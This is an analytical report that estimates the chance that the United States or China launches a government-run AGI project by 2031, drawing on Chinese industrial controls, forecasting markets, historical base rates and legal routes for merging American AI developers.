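Beijing has shown its power over AI companies most clearly in foreign deals. It ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. At home, the cyberspace regulator is checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' queries to Claude, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which cites Gizmodo. The AI committee of the state-founded World Internet Conference has also visited Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and others to discuss how they identify and manage risks. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed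 Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) presents these visits as a sweeping inspection, but regulators in many countries ask companies about risk management.

Control over chips would matter most for a national project. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had begun intervening in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output, and that Huawei had priority. RAND calls China's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient. If officials do decide who gets scarce chips, they can already favour one developer over another without owning either.

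Together, these measures keep people, technology and companies inside China. They would help prepare for a national project, because a government that planned to pool its researchers would first stop them from leaving, but they are just as useful to a government that only fears leaks, which is the motive Bloomberg's sources give. None of the measures is known to have made a Chinese company start or stop training a model.

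### The project Beijing does seem to be running

The best evidence that China can run a secret technological project comes from chipmaking. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep it from selling them to China.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. According to the report, Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and some recruits worked under false names. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. They compared the effort to the Manhattan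 Project. All of this comes from unnamed sources, so the details deserve some caution, but it matches the five-year plan's promise of unconventional measures for chips.

Supporters of the centralization view can fairly cite this as proof that the whole-nation system still works on private companies. The case also shows when Beijing resorts to that system. Engineers knew what they had to reproduce because ASML had already proved the machine was possible. No foreign supplier would sell one, and a private company would have struggled to fund years of work without a product. AGI does not fully meet any of these conditions. Nobody knows which design will work, Chinese developers can learn from American models through the public services that offer them, and investors are paying for several attempts.

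The first condition could change quickly. If an American company built AGI and kept it secret, Chinese leaders would know that it was possible and might be unable to obtain it. AGI would then look much more like the lithography machine, and a project to reproduce it would fit Beijing's past behavior.

The chip programme could also cause a dispute over how to resolve Carlini's question, because the wording does not require a project to aim at AGI. Someone might argue that a lithography project costing more than $10 billion already counts. A judge should probably reject this, because the machines would also make chips for phones, cars and weapons.

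### About seven months behind

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates are roughly consistent. Both predate GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

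Such averages may make Chinese developers look better than they are, since some of their progress comes from copying American models, as the House investigation found. But the averages may also be unfair to them, because they compare companies with very different amounts of compute.

A leader who believes that AGI will decide the balance of power could see a gap of this size as a reason to pool Chinese developers' resources. At fivefold growth a year, a seven-month gap in frontier training corresponds to about 2.6 times as much compute. Three or four Chinese developers of similar size could get that much by merging. They would also need to explore less than the Americans, whose products already show which methods work. If automated research then let American laboratories improve faster and faster, as many of them expect, each month of waiting would put China further behind than the last.

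A merger would only pool the chips China already has. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese organizations own a tenth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. A project that took all of them would shut down the rest of China's AI industry and have about 2 million, only slightly more than the 1.74 million OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling every year, so the project would fall behind again within months unless its chip supply grew as fast. RAND concludes that even massive state support will struggle to remove the bottleneck created by export controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

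A leader who doubts that AGI is near would see the same gap as a reason to spread AI through the economy. A seven-month lag hardly matters to a car factory, and cheap open models are good enough for most work. China can use its strength in manufacturing while it waits for better domestic chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities are pushing Chinese developers toward goals other than AGI. Qian adds that scarce compute makes theories of AGI based on robots more attractive, because they give physical data and factories a larger role.

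The chip shortage currently favours diffusion, and more domestic chips would make a single national project easier to run. If the lithography programme succeeds between 2028 and 2030, Beijing would gain the means for a large AGI project shortly before the forecasting deadline, but it would still need a reason to start one.

### What outsiders could see

Some evidence of a secret project would be hard to hide, because Chinese developers' customers, investors and foreign users would notice changes at the companies.

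| Possible sign | Other explanations | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Several rival developers lose chips or delay models at once | Tighter export controls, faulty domestic chips | High, if one unknown user gets the chips |
| Senior researchers leave different companies and stop publishing | Travel limits, commercial secrecy | Moderate |
| A party leader takes charge of AGI, or a national "major project" appears | A reorganization, a collection of grants | High if public, but easy to conceal |
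| Construction of a very large cluster with its own power supply | Cloud services, the national computing network | High for the site, low for its purpose |
| Leading developers stop publishing weights | A decision to charge for them | Low |
| Officials talk more about AGI | Fashion, competition for funds | Very low |

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. The same method would work less well on China now. If Bloomberg's reports are right, many leading researchers already need permission to attend conferences abroad, so their absence would be weak evidence of a new project. A cluster of departures from DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance within a few months would be stronger evidence.

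Satellites can find a large site but can't show who is using it. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, Beijing gathers its developers at a nuclear power station, which would be conspicuous. Beijing could instead divide the training among existing data centres, and China's national computing network is supposed to make this easier. China also builds so much power and computing capacity that one more cluster would not stand out. A project based on embodied AI might need robot training centres, which local governments already fund openly, as well as a giant cluster.

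Official language is the weakest evidence either way. An analyst who searched Chinese documents for "AGI" would miss two relevant examples. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has described a system that feeds its own experience back into training and that found more than 100 new model designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese developers consider purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its newly committed code. Qian notes that neither called this recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), although American laboratories would recognize it as such.

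The lithography programme gives some idea of how long a secret project can go unreported. Reuters described the prototype after it had existed for most of a year, and the work behind it was much older. An AGI project might leak sooner, because it would have to take chips and staff from companies that are in the news every week. The loss of chips would probably show first, as companies raised prices, services slowed and several competitors failed to release models they had announced.

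## What past technologies and forecasters say about the odds

The political record shows which way each government leans, but not how likely either is to launch a project. Forecasters usually estimate that by counting how often governments built comparable technologies and then adjusting for what is different now. Their estimates range from about 10% to almost 80%, mostly because they are forecasting different events.

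### Eleven participants and a 34% chance

The most careful forecast so far comes from the IAPS workshop, which *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes in full. Participants forecast who would build AIR-10, a system that makes research on algorithms ten times faster, if it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. IAPS listed 82 potential participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy who had worked for organizations such as the Pentagon, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

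The participants met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which resembles the Delphi method but doesn't push the group towards a consensus. After some training in how to express uncertainty, each participant wrote down a probability and their reasons without seeing anyone else's. IAPS then revealed all the forecasts under pseudonyms and showed the group data on past technologies. After a discussion, everyone gave a final forecast, and IAPS averaged these.

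The result was a 34% chance that a government-led project builds AIR-10 first and acquires it. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The forecasters' estimate probably deserves somewhat more weight, because skilled forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the coming year, though there is little evidence for longer periods.

Participants also gave 90% intervals, which averaged 11% to 61%. IAPS asked them for the range that would probably contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The intervals were so wide that the typical participant could imagine learning something that would halve the forecast or nearly double it.

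Talking to each other did little to change the forecasters' estimates. Eight of the 11 forecasters raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but the first estimates still closely predicted the final ones (R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The intervals did not narrow either.

Participants most often cited China as a reason to expect a project. Three said one would become more likely if China seemed close to matching American AI. Another cited the US government's long involvement in risky technology, although there have been fewer such projects since the Cold War.

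Participants gave more reasons against than for. Four expected officials to prefer a supporting role, either because they favor free markets or because the government lacks expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize anything. Three expected officials to acquire the system only after a company had built it, which wouldn't count, and one doubted that Washington would spend enough to compete.

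One participant also expected companies to "easily break" AIR-10 "without any government attention". That now looks less likely. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, publicly warned that upcoming models could automate AI research, and members of Congress responded the same day, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

IAPS also asked how likely each of its five forms of project was to finish first. Like the 34%, these probabilities don't measure the chance that a project will launch.

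| Form | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Officials need not pick a winner | The companies are rivals |
| Single contractor | 9% | Companies would gain funding and some legal protection | Officials would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Officials could ban private AGI research and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
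| Nationalization midway | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand quick action | Officials may see a model's importance only after training ends |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | It would be a fast response to an adversary's breakthrough | Companies already want to build the system |

The two forms that companies might join willingly account for two-thirds of the total. The consortium has the largest share partly because IAPS defined it so broadly. Participants gave a 46% chance that, if a government-led project builds AIR-10 first, the military or an intelligence agency will control it.

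### Five ways to choose the comparison

For its historical data, IAPS sorted 35 American innovations into five reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases. For each class, it counted how many came from a project that met its test of government leadership.

| Reference class | What belongs in it | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions that spread through the whole economy | 40% |
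| Ambitious science and engineering | Feasible technologies that a serious field was explicitly trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Past AI developments | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23% |

AIR-10 could have all five features. IAPS therefore built a tool that uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then predicts that chance for a technology with all five. With equal weights, it gives 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. A plain average of the five shares would give 52%, so the choice of method alone changes the estimate by seven points.

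The choice of reference class matters more. Megaprojects have the highest share, but they are probably the worst guide to AGI. Governments led most very expensive projects in the past because few companies could pay for them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone now expect to make capital investments of more than 2% of US GDP in 2026, over twenty times the threshold for a megaproject, without government money. Without megaprojects, the unweighted average falls to 46%. It falls further to 41% if past AI developments also count double because they involve the most similar work and often the same companies.

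Past AI developments are also an imperfect guide, because most of those models had little military value when they appeared, so officials had no strong reason to want control. Nobody has a set of past cases that combine the three features that matter here: high cost, private financing and decisive importance for national security.

The 35 innovations are spread over five classes, so changing whether one case counts as government-led can shift its class's share by ten points or more. None of the 35 was nationalized midway, which suggests that this is rare, but a sample that small could easily miss something that happens once in 50 cases.

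### A second count, in war and peace

A separate count of 27.5 important technologies from 1880 to 2023 gives a lower figure of 28% (7.7 out of 27.5). A technology counts as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half of the important decisions just before it first worked, with fractions where several parties shared control. The electronic computer, for example, counts as one-third government-controlled.

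The government seems more likely to control a technology in wartime. It controlled 5.37 of 15.5 technologies (35%) during the two world wars and the Cold War, and 2.33 of 12 (19%) in the remaining years. It also seems more likely to control expensive technologies. It controlled three of the eight (38%) that would cost their final developer a billion dollars or more today, scaled by GDP, and 4.7 of the 19.5 cheaper ones (24%).

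Frontier AI is expensive, so one can count each costly case three times:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 31%

The factor of three is a judgement, but no factor, however large, could raise the estimate above 38%, because that is the share among the costly cases.

These differences are all uncertain. If the 27.5 technologies were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95% interval around 28% would be about 15% to 47%, and the interval for the eight costly ones would be 14% to 69%. The gap between war and peace is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

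Some of the coding is also open to dispute. The decoding of the human genome scores zero, although the US government initiated the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. Changing that entry to a full point would raise the peacetime share from 19% to 28%. The airplane also scores zero, which fits the Wright brothers' machine but not the bombers of the Second World War. AGI could be similarly hard to code if a company builds the first version and a government builds the version that matters militarily.

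The second count's 28% is lower than the workshop's 59% partly because it includes inventions made outside the United States. For example, a German built the first practical automobile in 1886, so the count lists the automobile as a technology the US government did not control. IAPS left the automobile out. The 28% is therefore probably too low for a question that assumes an American invention.

Both data sets include only technologies that somebody succeeded in building, a limit that matters even more for predicting a launch. If a government starts a project and fails, as DARPA did with the Strategic Computing Initiative, the technology is either missing from the data or recorded as a private success years later. The base rates are therefore evidence about who finishes first, which governments must do less often than they launch projects.

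### What the markets are worth

The forecast on Carlini's question is the highest and the least trustworthy. In April 2026, Manifold Markets showed a 42% chance of a yes by 2027 and 77% by 2030, the same as in December 2025. Only seven people had traded on the question, staking a total of 221 units of play money, less than a quarter of the 1,000 that the site offers each newcomer. In April 2025, five traders had put the chance of a yes by 2026 at 34%, and it has since fallen to 8%.

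The $10 billion threshold partly explains the high price. One trader who bought "yes" said, "oh wow 10B is nothing". But *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) concluded that readers were probably too confident in their answers to Carlini's 30 questions, although it was too early to grade those answers.

A second market, Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, has much stricter conditions. For it to resolve as a yes, at least 200 researchers must move to a secure site, the project must be primarily a matter of national security, and it must spend $1 trillion on computing power before the market closes. The price was 40% with 38 traders in December 2024 and 35% with 42 traders a month later. Those prices are now out of date, and they looked too high even then, since $1 trillion is more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026.

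Metaculus, a platform where forecasters compete for accuracy rather than money, has larger groups. On 26 October 2026, 97 of its forecasters together gave an 11% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. The figure was 10% two years earlier, in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021). It may have barely changed through the alarms of 2026 because forecasters saw no reason to change their minds. But the question had gained only seven forecasters since 2024, so it could equally be that few people looked at it again.

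Similar questions on the site have similar forecasts. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave a government a 15% chance and a for-profit company 76%. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that a nationalized organization would develop the first AGI. This was slightly higher than the chance they gave a government project of any kind, which makes little sense because the broader category includes the narrower one, so differences of a few points on these questions are not meaningful.

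Metaculus also has a question about launch dates, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020). Its median answer was November 2027 in October 2025 and February 2028 a year later. These medians are weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's date because many of the 91 forecasters had evidently not updated. In the October 2026 reading, the middle half of the forecast began on 10 July 2026, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed.

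Two more forecasts concern government control of private AI companies. In June 2026, 111 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 23% chance that the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029, up from 20% in October 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a contract on whether Washington takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030. It cost 37 cents on the dollar in March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (PredictMarketCap, *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*, 2026). According to Octagon AI, the price fell nine points in a day in April and regained them two days later with no known cause, which suggests that a few traders could move it.

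The Kalshi and Metaculus forecasts are closer than they look because Kalshi's covers an extra year. If the yearly risk stays constant, Metaculus' 23% over two and a half years becomes about 31% by the end of 2029 and 44% by the end of 2031. However, a government takeover of one small company would count as a yes, while a new government laboratory would not.

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Participants |
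|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, Carlini's test, by 2030 | 77% | April 2026 | 7 |
| Launch of a trillion-dollar US project before 2029 | 35% | January 2025 | 42 |
| Launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project | Median February 2028 | October 2026 | 91 |
| US control of any AI company or project before 2029 | 23% | June 2026 | 111 |
| A government project develops AGI first | 11% | October 2026 | 97 |
| A US government project builds AIR-10 first, if it arrives in the US by 2035 | 34% | 2025 | 11 |

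The last two rows are the most useful because their definitions are reasonably clear, and either the procedure or the number of forecasters gives some protection against one person's whim.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have changed much faster than forecasts of who will build it. In February 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was April 2033, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. By late October, the median was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people have contributed to the forecast.

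Metaculus's definition requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* uses a looser description, roughly an AI that can learn and reason across problems as a person does. In April, its traders put the chance at 29%. AIR-10 doesn't need robotic hands, so it could arrive well before the Metaculus system.

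Officials who think AGI is two years away have more reason to start a project before the end of 2031 than officials who expect it later, but less time to overtake the companies already building it. Anyone who shortens their AGI timeline should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a launch by more than their estimate of the chance that a government will build AGI first, and might reasonably lower the second estimate.

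### From finishing first to launching

The two better forecasts are about finishing first, so they need to be converted into a chance of launching by the end of 2031. The calculation below is one way to do this for the United States, starting with the workshop's forecast. Every input except the 34% is illustrative, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

1. **AGI timing.** The Metaculus forecast implies roughly a 73% chance of general AI by the end of 2035. AIR-10 is easier, so take 80%, and assume a 90% chance that it appears first in the United States. The workshop's condition then has a 72% chance of being true, and 0.34 × 0.72 gives a 24% chance that a US government project builds AIR-10 first by 2035.
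2. **Launch date.** Some of those projects would start after 2031. Assume that three-quarters start before the deadline, since a project that wins by 2035 can't start very late. This leaves 18%.
3. **Projects that start but do not finish first.** A company might beat the government, Congress might cancel the project, or the work might run past 2035. Assume that half of the projects launched by 2031 finish first. There are then twice as many launches as winners.

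Together:

0.34 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 37%

The third input is the hardest to defend because it depends on the type of project. A consortium that absorbed all the leading American developers would have few domestic rivals, so its chance of finishing first would be well above half. A government laboratory starting from nothing would have a much lower chance.

Metaculus' 11% has no deadline and covers every country. Assume that two-thirds of the winning projects would launch by the end of 2031, that half of all launched projects finish first, as before, and that four-fifths of the launches would be American:

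0.11 × 0.67 ÷ 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 12%

Applying the same method to the two forecasts gives 37% for one and 12% for the other. The workshop used a better procedure and a definition that matches the strict sense of a government-run project, but it had only 11 participants and took place before the events of 2026. Metaculus has more forecasters and a newer figure, but many of those forecasters may not have thought about the question lately. There is no good reason to prefer either forecast, so we take their average, which is about 25%.

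### How 2026 should change the estimate

Some events in 2026 make a launch more likely. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so legal compulsion is no longer only theoretical. The companies also need money, which gives them a reason to accept a large federal contract. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for the year. The earlier forecast dates for AGI also make a launch more likely, but the timing inputs already include them.

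Washington responded to the year's alarms with investigations, an export order and a voluntary accord, which counts against a government-run project. After Wang's warning, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In a September poll cited by Townhall, a majority of respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Workshop participants had worried that voters would oppose nationalization, but did not list public hostility to AGI itself as an obstacle.

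We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a year of alarms without a project should lower the probability of a launch by 2031. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act late and suddenly, so such a year would still be fairly likely if a launch were coming, say 60%. If no launch were coming, it would be more likely, say 80%. Dividing 60% by 80% gives 0.75, and multiplying the odds by that factor lowers them from 1 to 3 (a probability of 25%) to 1 to 4 (20%). The 60% and 80% are also illustrative.

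A five-point drop is small for such an eventful year, but the events were ambiguous. A request to Congress for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips for one training programme would be much stronger evidence. If such a request were ten times as likely when a launch is coming as when one isn't, it would raise a 20% probability of a launch to about 71%.

The next table shows how much the American estimate depends on its inputs. Each row changes one input, and results are rounded to the nearest five points.

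| Change | Chance of a US launch by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Use only the workshop | 30% |
| Use only Metaculus | 10% |
| Replace the workshop's 34% with the historical tool's 59% | 30% |
| One-third of launched projects finish first | 30% |
| Two-thirds of launched projects finish first | 15% |
| Ignore the events of 2026 | 25% |

### Adding China

No forecast of similar quality covers a Chinese launch. China could merge its AI developers more easily than the US could, but so far it has shown more interest in spreading AI through its economy. A 10% chance of a launch by the end of 2031 is therefore a reasonable illustrative figure.

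Simply adding 10% to 20% would count some futures twice, because both governments might launch. If the two decisions were independent, the chance of at least one launch would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. But they probably aren't independent. A breakthrough that convinced one government that AGI was close would tend to convince the other, and a public project in one country would alarm its rival. Suppose that an American launch raises the chance of a Chinese one to 30%. The chance that both launch is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, and the chance of at least one is:

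20% + 10% − 6% = 24%

Under these assumptions, the chance that China launches a project without an American launch is 5%. A stronger correlation between the two countries' launches brings the chance that at least one launches closer to 20%, because more of the Chinese launches then happen in futures where the United States also launches.

The combined estimate is therefore about a one-in-four chance that the United States or China launches a large government-run AGI project, in the strict sense, by the end of 2031. The same method gives 12% if the chances are 10% for the United States and 5% for China, and 36% if they are 30% and 15%. The true uncertainty is wider than this range because the method could be wrong.

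The chance that the US government launches a project by the end of 2031 and builds AIR-10 before anyone else is about 10%, assuming that half of such projects would finish first.

The probability of meeting Carlini's test is higher, at about 35%. This estimate assumes that most strict projects would cost enough and be public enough to meet the test, which accounts for 20 of the 24 percentage points assigned to a strict project. It also assumes that, if no strict project starts, there is a one-in-five chance that one of the governments puts $10 billion into a single AI programme without controlling a frontier model, which adds another 15 points. The obvious candidate is an enlarged and more unified Genesis Mission. The total is less than half the probability given by seven traders on Manifold.

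## How a rival project could push private developers together

If Beijing combined its leading developers, American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would face a single competitor with several companies' chips and a government's backing. Aschenbrenner expects fear of China to end in a merger of the American laboratories that is "voluntary" only in name. A foreign project could easily frighten American companies and officials, but the companies would still compete for customers, researchers and chips, so somebody would need both a good reason and the legal power to merge them.

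Consolidation means combining separate developers' staff, chips or models into fewer projects. It doesn't have to produce a government-run project, because the merged companies could keep control of their own training.

### What three developers would gain

Suppose three developers have equal numbers of chips and pool them for a single training run. The run gets three times the compute that any of them could manage alone. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a developer working alone would catch up after t years, where 5ᵗ = 3:

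t = ln 3 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.10 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.68 years

That is about eight months, slightly more than the average of seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones. If a Chinese merger closed that gap, a similar American merger could reopen it.

Real developers have unequal resources, which affects who would want to merge. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used 4.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Pooling would give OpenAI 2.6 times its own compute, worth about seven months, and Anthropic 3.8 times its own, worth about ten months. The company with the most chips gains the least from pooling and probably gives away the most valuable secrets.

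The full eight-month gain also depends on every chip working on the common run and every researcher staying. Three problems would reduce it.

1. **Duplicated research.** Each team would want to keep its own line of work going until somebody proved that another team's was better. Assume that a fifth of the pooled chips go on repeating one another's experiments.
2. **Incompatible systems.** Google trains its models on chips of its own design, while most other developers rely heavily on Nvidia's. Code written for one kind runs badly or not at all on the other, and distant data centres need very fast links to train one model. Assume that a quarter of the remaining compute is unusable.
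3. **Departing staff.** Some researchers would refuse to work for a former rival or for the government. Assume that the ones who stay get a fifth less out of each chip.

| Assumptions | Effective compute, with one developer as 1 | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect merger | 3.0 | 8 months |
| With duplicated research | 2.4 | 6.5 months |
| With incompatible systems as well | 1.8 | 4.4 months |
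| With departing staff as well | 1.44 | 2.7 months |

All three reductions are illustrative, but none is extreme, and together they remove two-thirds of the gain. If the reorganization also interrupted training for three months, the developers would have done better to stay separate.

The table leaves out the benefit of sharing ways to train models more efficiently. Each developer has probably found some that the other two lack. If sharing them made training 1.5 times as efficient, it would add about three months. However, companies can share ideas without merging their chips or staff, so this is partly an argument for a looser arrangement.

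### The routes and their obstacles

**Antitrust relief** comes first, because competitors who pool resources risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company harmed by one can sue for three times its losses. Congress reduced this risk for joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which requires courts to weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Partners who notify the government of the venture owe only the actual losses if they lose in court. Three developers could fairly safely use the law to study new chips or test safeguards together. It would protect them much less if they also agreed to give up their separate research, which a single AGI project would require.

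Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which is little used, offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor "voluntary agreements" between competitors for national defence, and a company that keeps to the agreement can cite it as a defence in an antitrust suit. The attorney general first has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement during the Covid pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. Antitrust law might therefore well stop developers from merging their research without White House support, but would only delay them if they had it.

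**A government consortium** would use this protection. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would sign contracts with several developers, Congress would fund the project, and a single management team would run the training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as an open question how a US national project could bring in other developers. The companies would have to agree on whose design to use, who owns the model, and whether they may keep selling competing products. Congress could refuse to fund the project, and any company could decline to sign.

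**Priority allocation** would make it harder for developers to stay out of a project the government favoured. If officials decided who received new chips, turbines and transformers, a developer outside that project might have to join it or stop training frontier models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act might allow this, because it lets the president control the distribution of supplies that defence requires. The state project could then take up so much compute that nobody else could do a frontier run, and the government wouldn't have to nationalize any company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

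Several things could stop the government from pushing developers together by allocating chips. Before controlling a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. Developers would challenge that finding in court and keep training on the chips they already have, unless officials tried to allocate those too. Allocation could also keep developers apart, because an administration that wanted several strong companies could give each a quota.

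**Shared security facilities** are the least disruptive way to bring developers together. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy could offer guarded sites where developers rent space under ordinary contracts. Each company could keep its models in its own locked building, so the companies would share guards, networks and vetting but no research.

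Foreign researchers without clearances and each company's fear of leaks to the others would be obstacles to sharing a secure site. A single site would also be a more tempting target. But once several developers had chips and security-cleared staff in one place, officials could merge their work much faster. Shared security might therefore be the most important step, even though it looks like the smallest.

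**Defensive mergers** would need only officials' approval. Company boards and shareholders would decide, and the companies would then notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Clayton Act bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a deal between two of the three largest developers would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. An administration worried about China might decline to sue, but state attorneys general still could, and European and British regulators could object because the companies sell there too.

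Smaller developers would have an easier time with regulators but would gain less from merging. Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than OpenAI alone. With Anthropic, the three would have had about 2.8 million, 1.6 times OpenAI's compute. By the earlier calculation, that would amount to a lead of less than four months over OpenAI, not counting any losses from merging.

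**A forced merger** would need a new law, because no existing statute gives the president a general power to order two companies to combine. The limits on seizing a single laboratory would also apply to seizing several. The United States did something similar with railways in December 1917, when President Woodrow Wilson took control of most of them under a 1916 law. Federal managers ran them as one system until March 1920, while the railway companies kept their ownership and received compensation. Congress could copy this model for data centres, which, like railways, are large, fixed and easy to count, but not for researchers, who can resign.

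### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It feared a race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case and gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

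OpenAI's promise to step aside probably no longer guides the company. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published on 26 April, set out five new principles and did not repeat the promise. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and Altman did not announce that he was withdrawing any part of it.

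Under the charter, OpenAI would have given up its own attempt to build AGI and assigned its staff to help another developer, whereas under the new principles it would cooperate for a while and then presumably resume its own attempt. Altman also promises to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", which is hard to reconcile with merging the leading developers.

A Chinese state project would have been unlikely to trigger even the original promise. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the project was value-aligned, and American export controls would have restricted the help OpenAI could give. The promise was more relevant to a domestic rival or an American government project. A Chinese project could have mattered indirectly if it had led Washington to start its own project, which OpenAI might then have felt bound to assist.

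### What earlier companies actually merged

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest precedent, because it was a foreign government's AI programme that American companies feared would give Japan control of the computer market. Japan's trade ministry started the ten-year project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer that used many processors at once and reasoned by formal logic.

American computer and chip companies responded before Washington did. In late 1982, several of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company in Austin, Texas. They chose Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency and deputy director of the CIA, to lead it. Despite his background, MCC took no government money for many years. The founders also took a legal risk, which Congress reduced with the 1984 cooperative research law.

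The government's own response, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, began in 1983. DARPA wanted companies and universities to build separate parts that it would join into one system, much as NASA had done for Apollo. By 1985 DARPA was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them companies. Insiders later blamed the programme's failure partly on poor integration and communication. Britain also responded to Japan with the Alvey Programme, which funded computing and AI research from 1984 to 1990.

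The Fifth Generation project led to one joint laboratory, a large set of grants and a change in the law, but American computer companies kept competing with each other to sell machines. The project failed commercially, so companies that had merged in a panic in 1982 would have given up a great deal to match a threat that never materialized.

SEMATECH followed in 1987, when 14 American chipmakers formed a consortium to improve manufacturing. Its founders worried about Japan's success in memory chips, not the Fifth Generation project. The federal government paid about half the cost until the mid-1990s. SEMATECH is a better model for an AI consortium than MCC because it combined public money with private management. Like MCC, though, it stopped well short of developing shared products.

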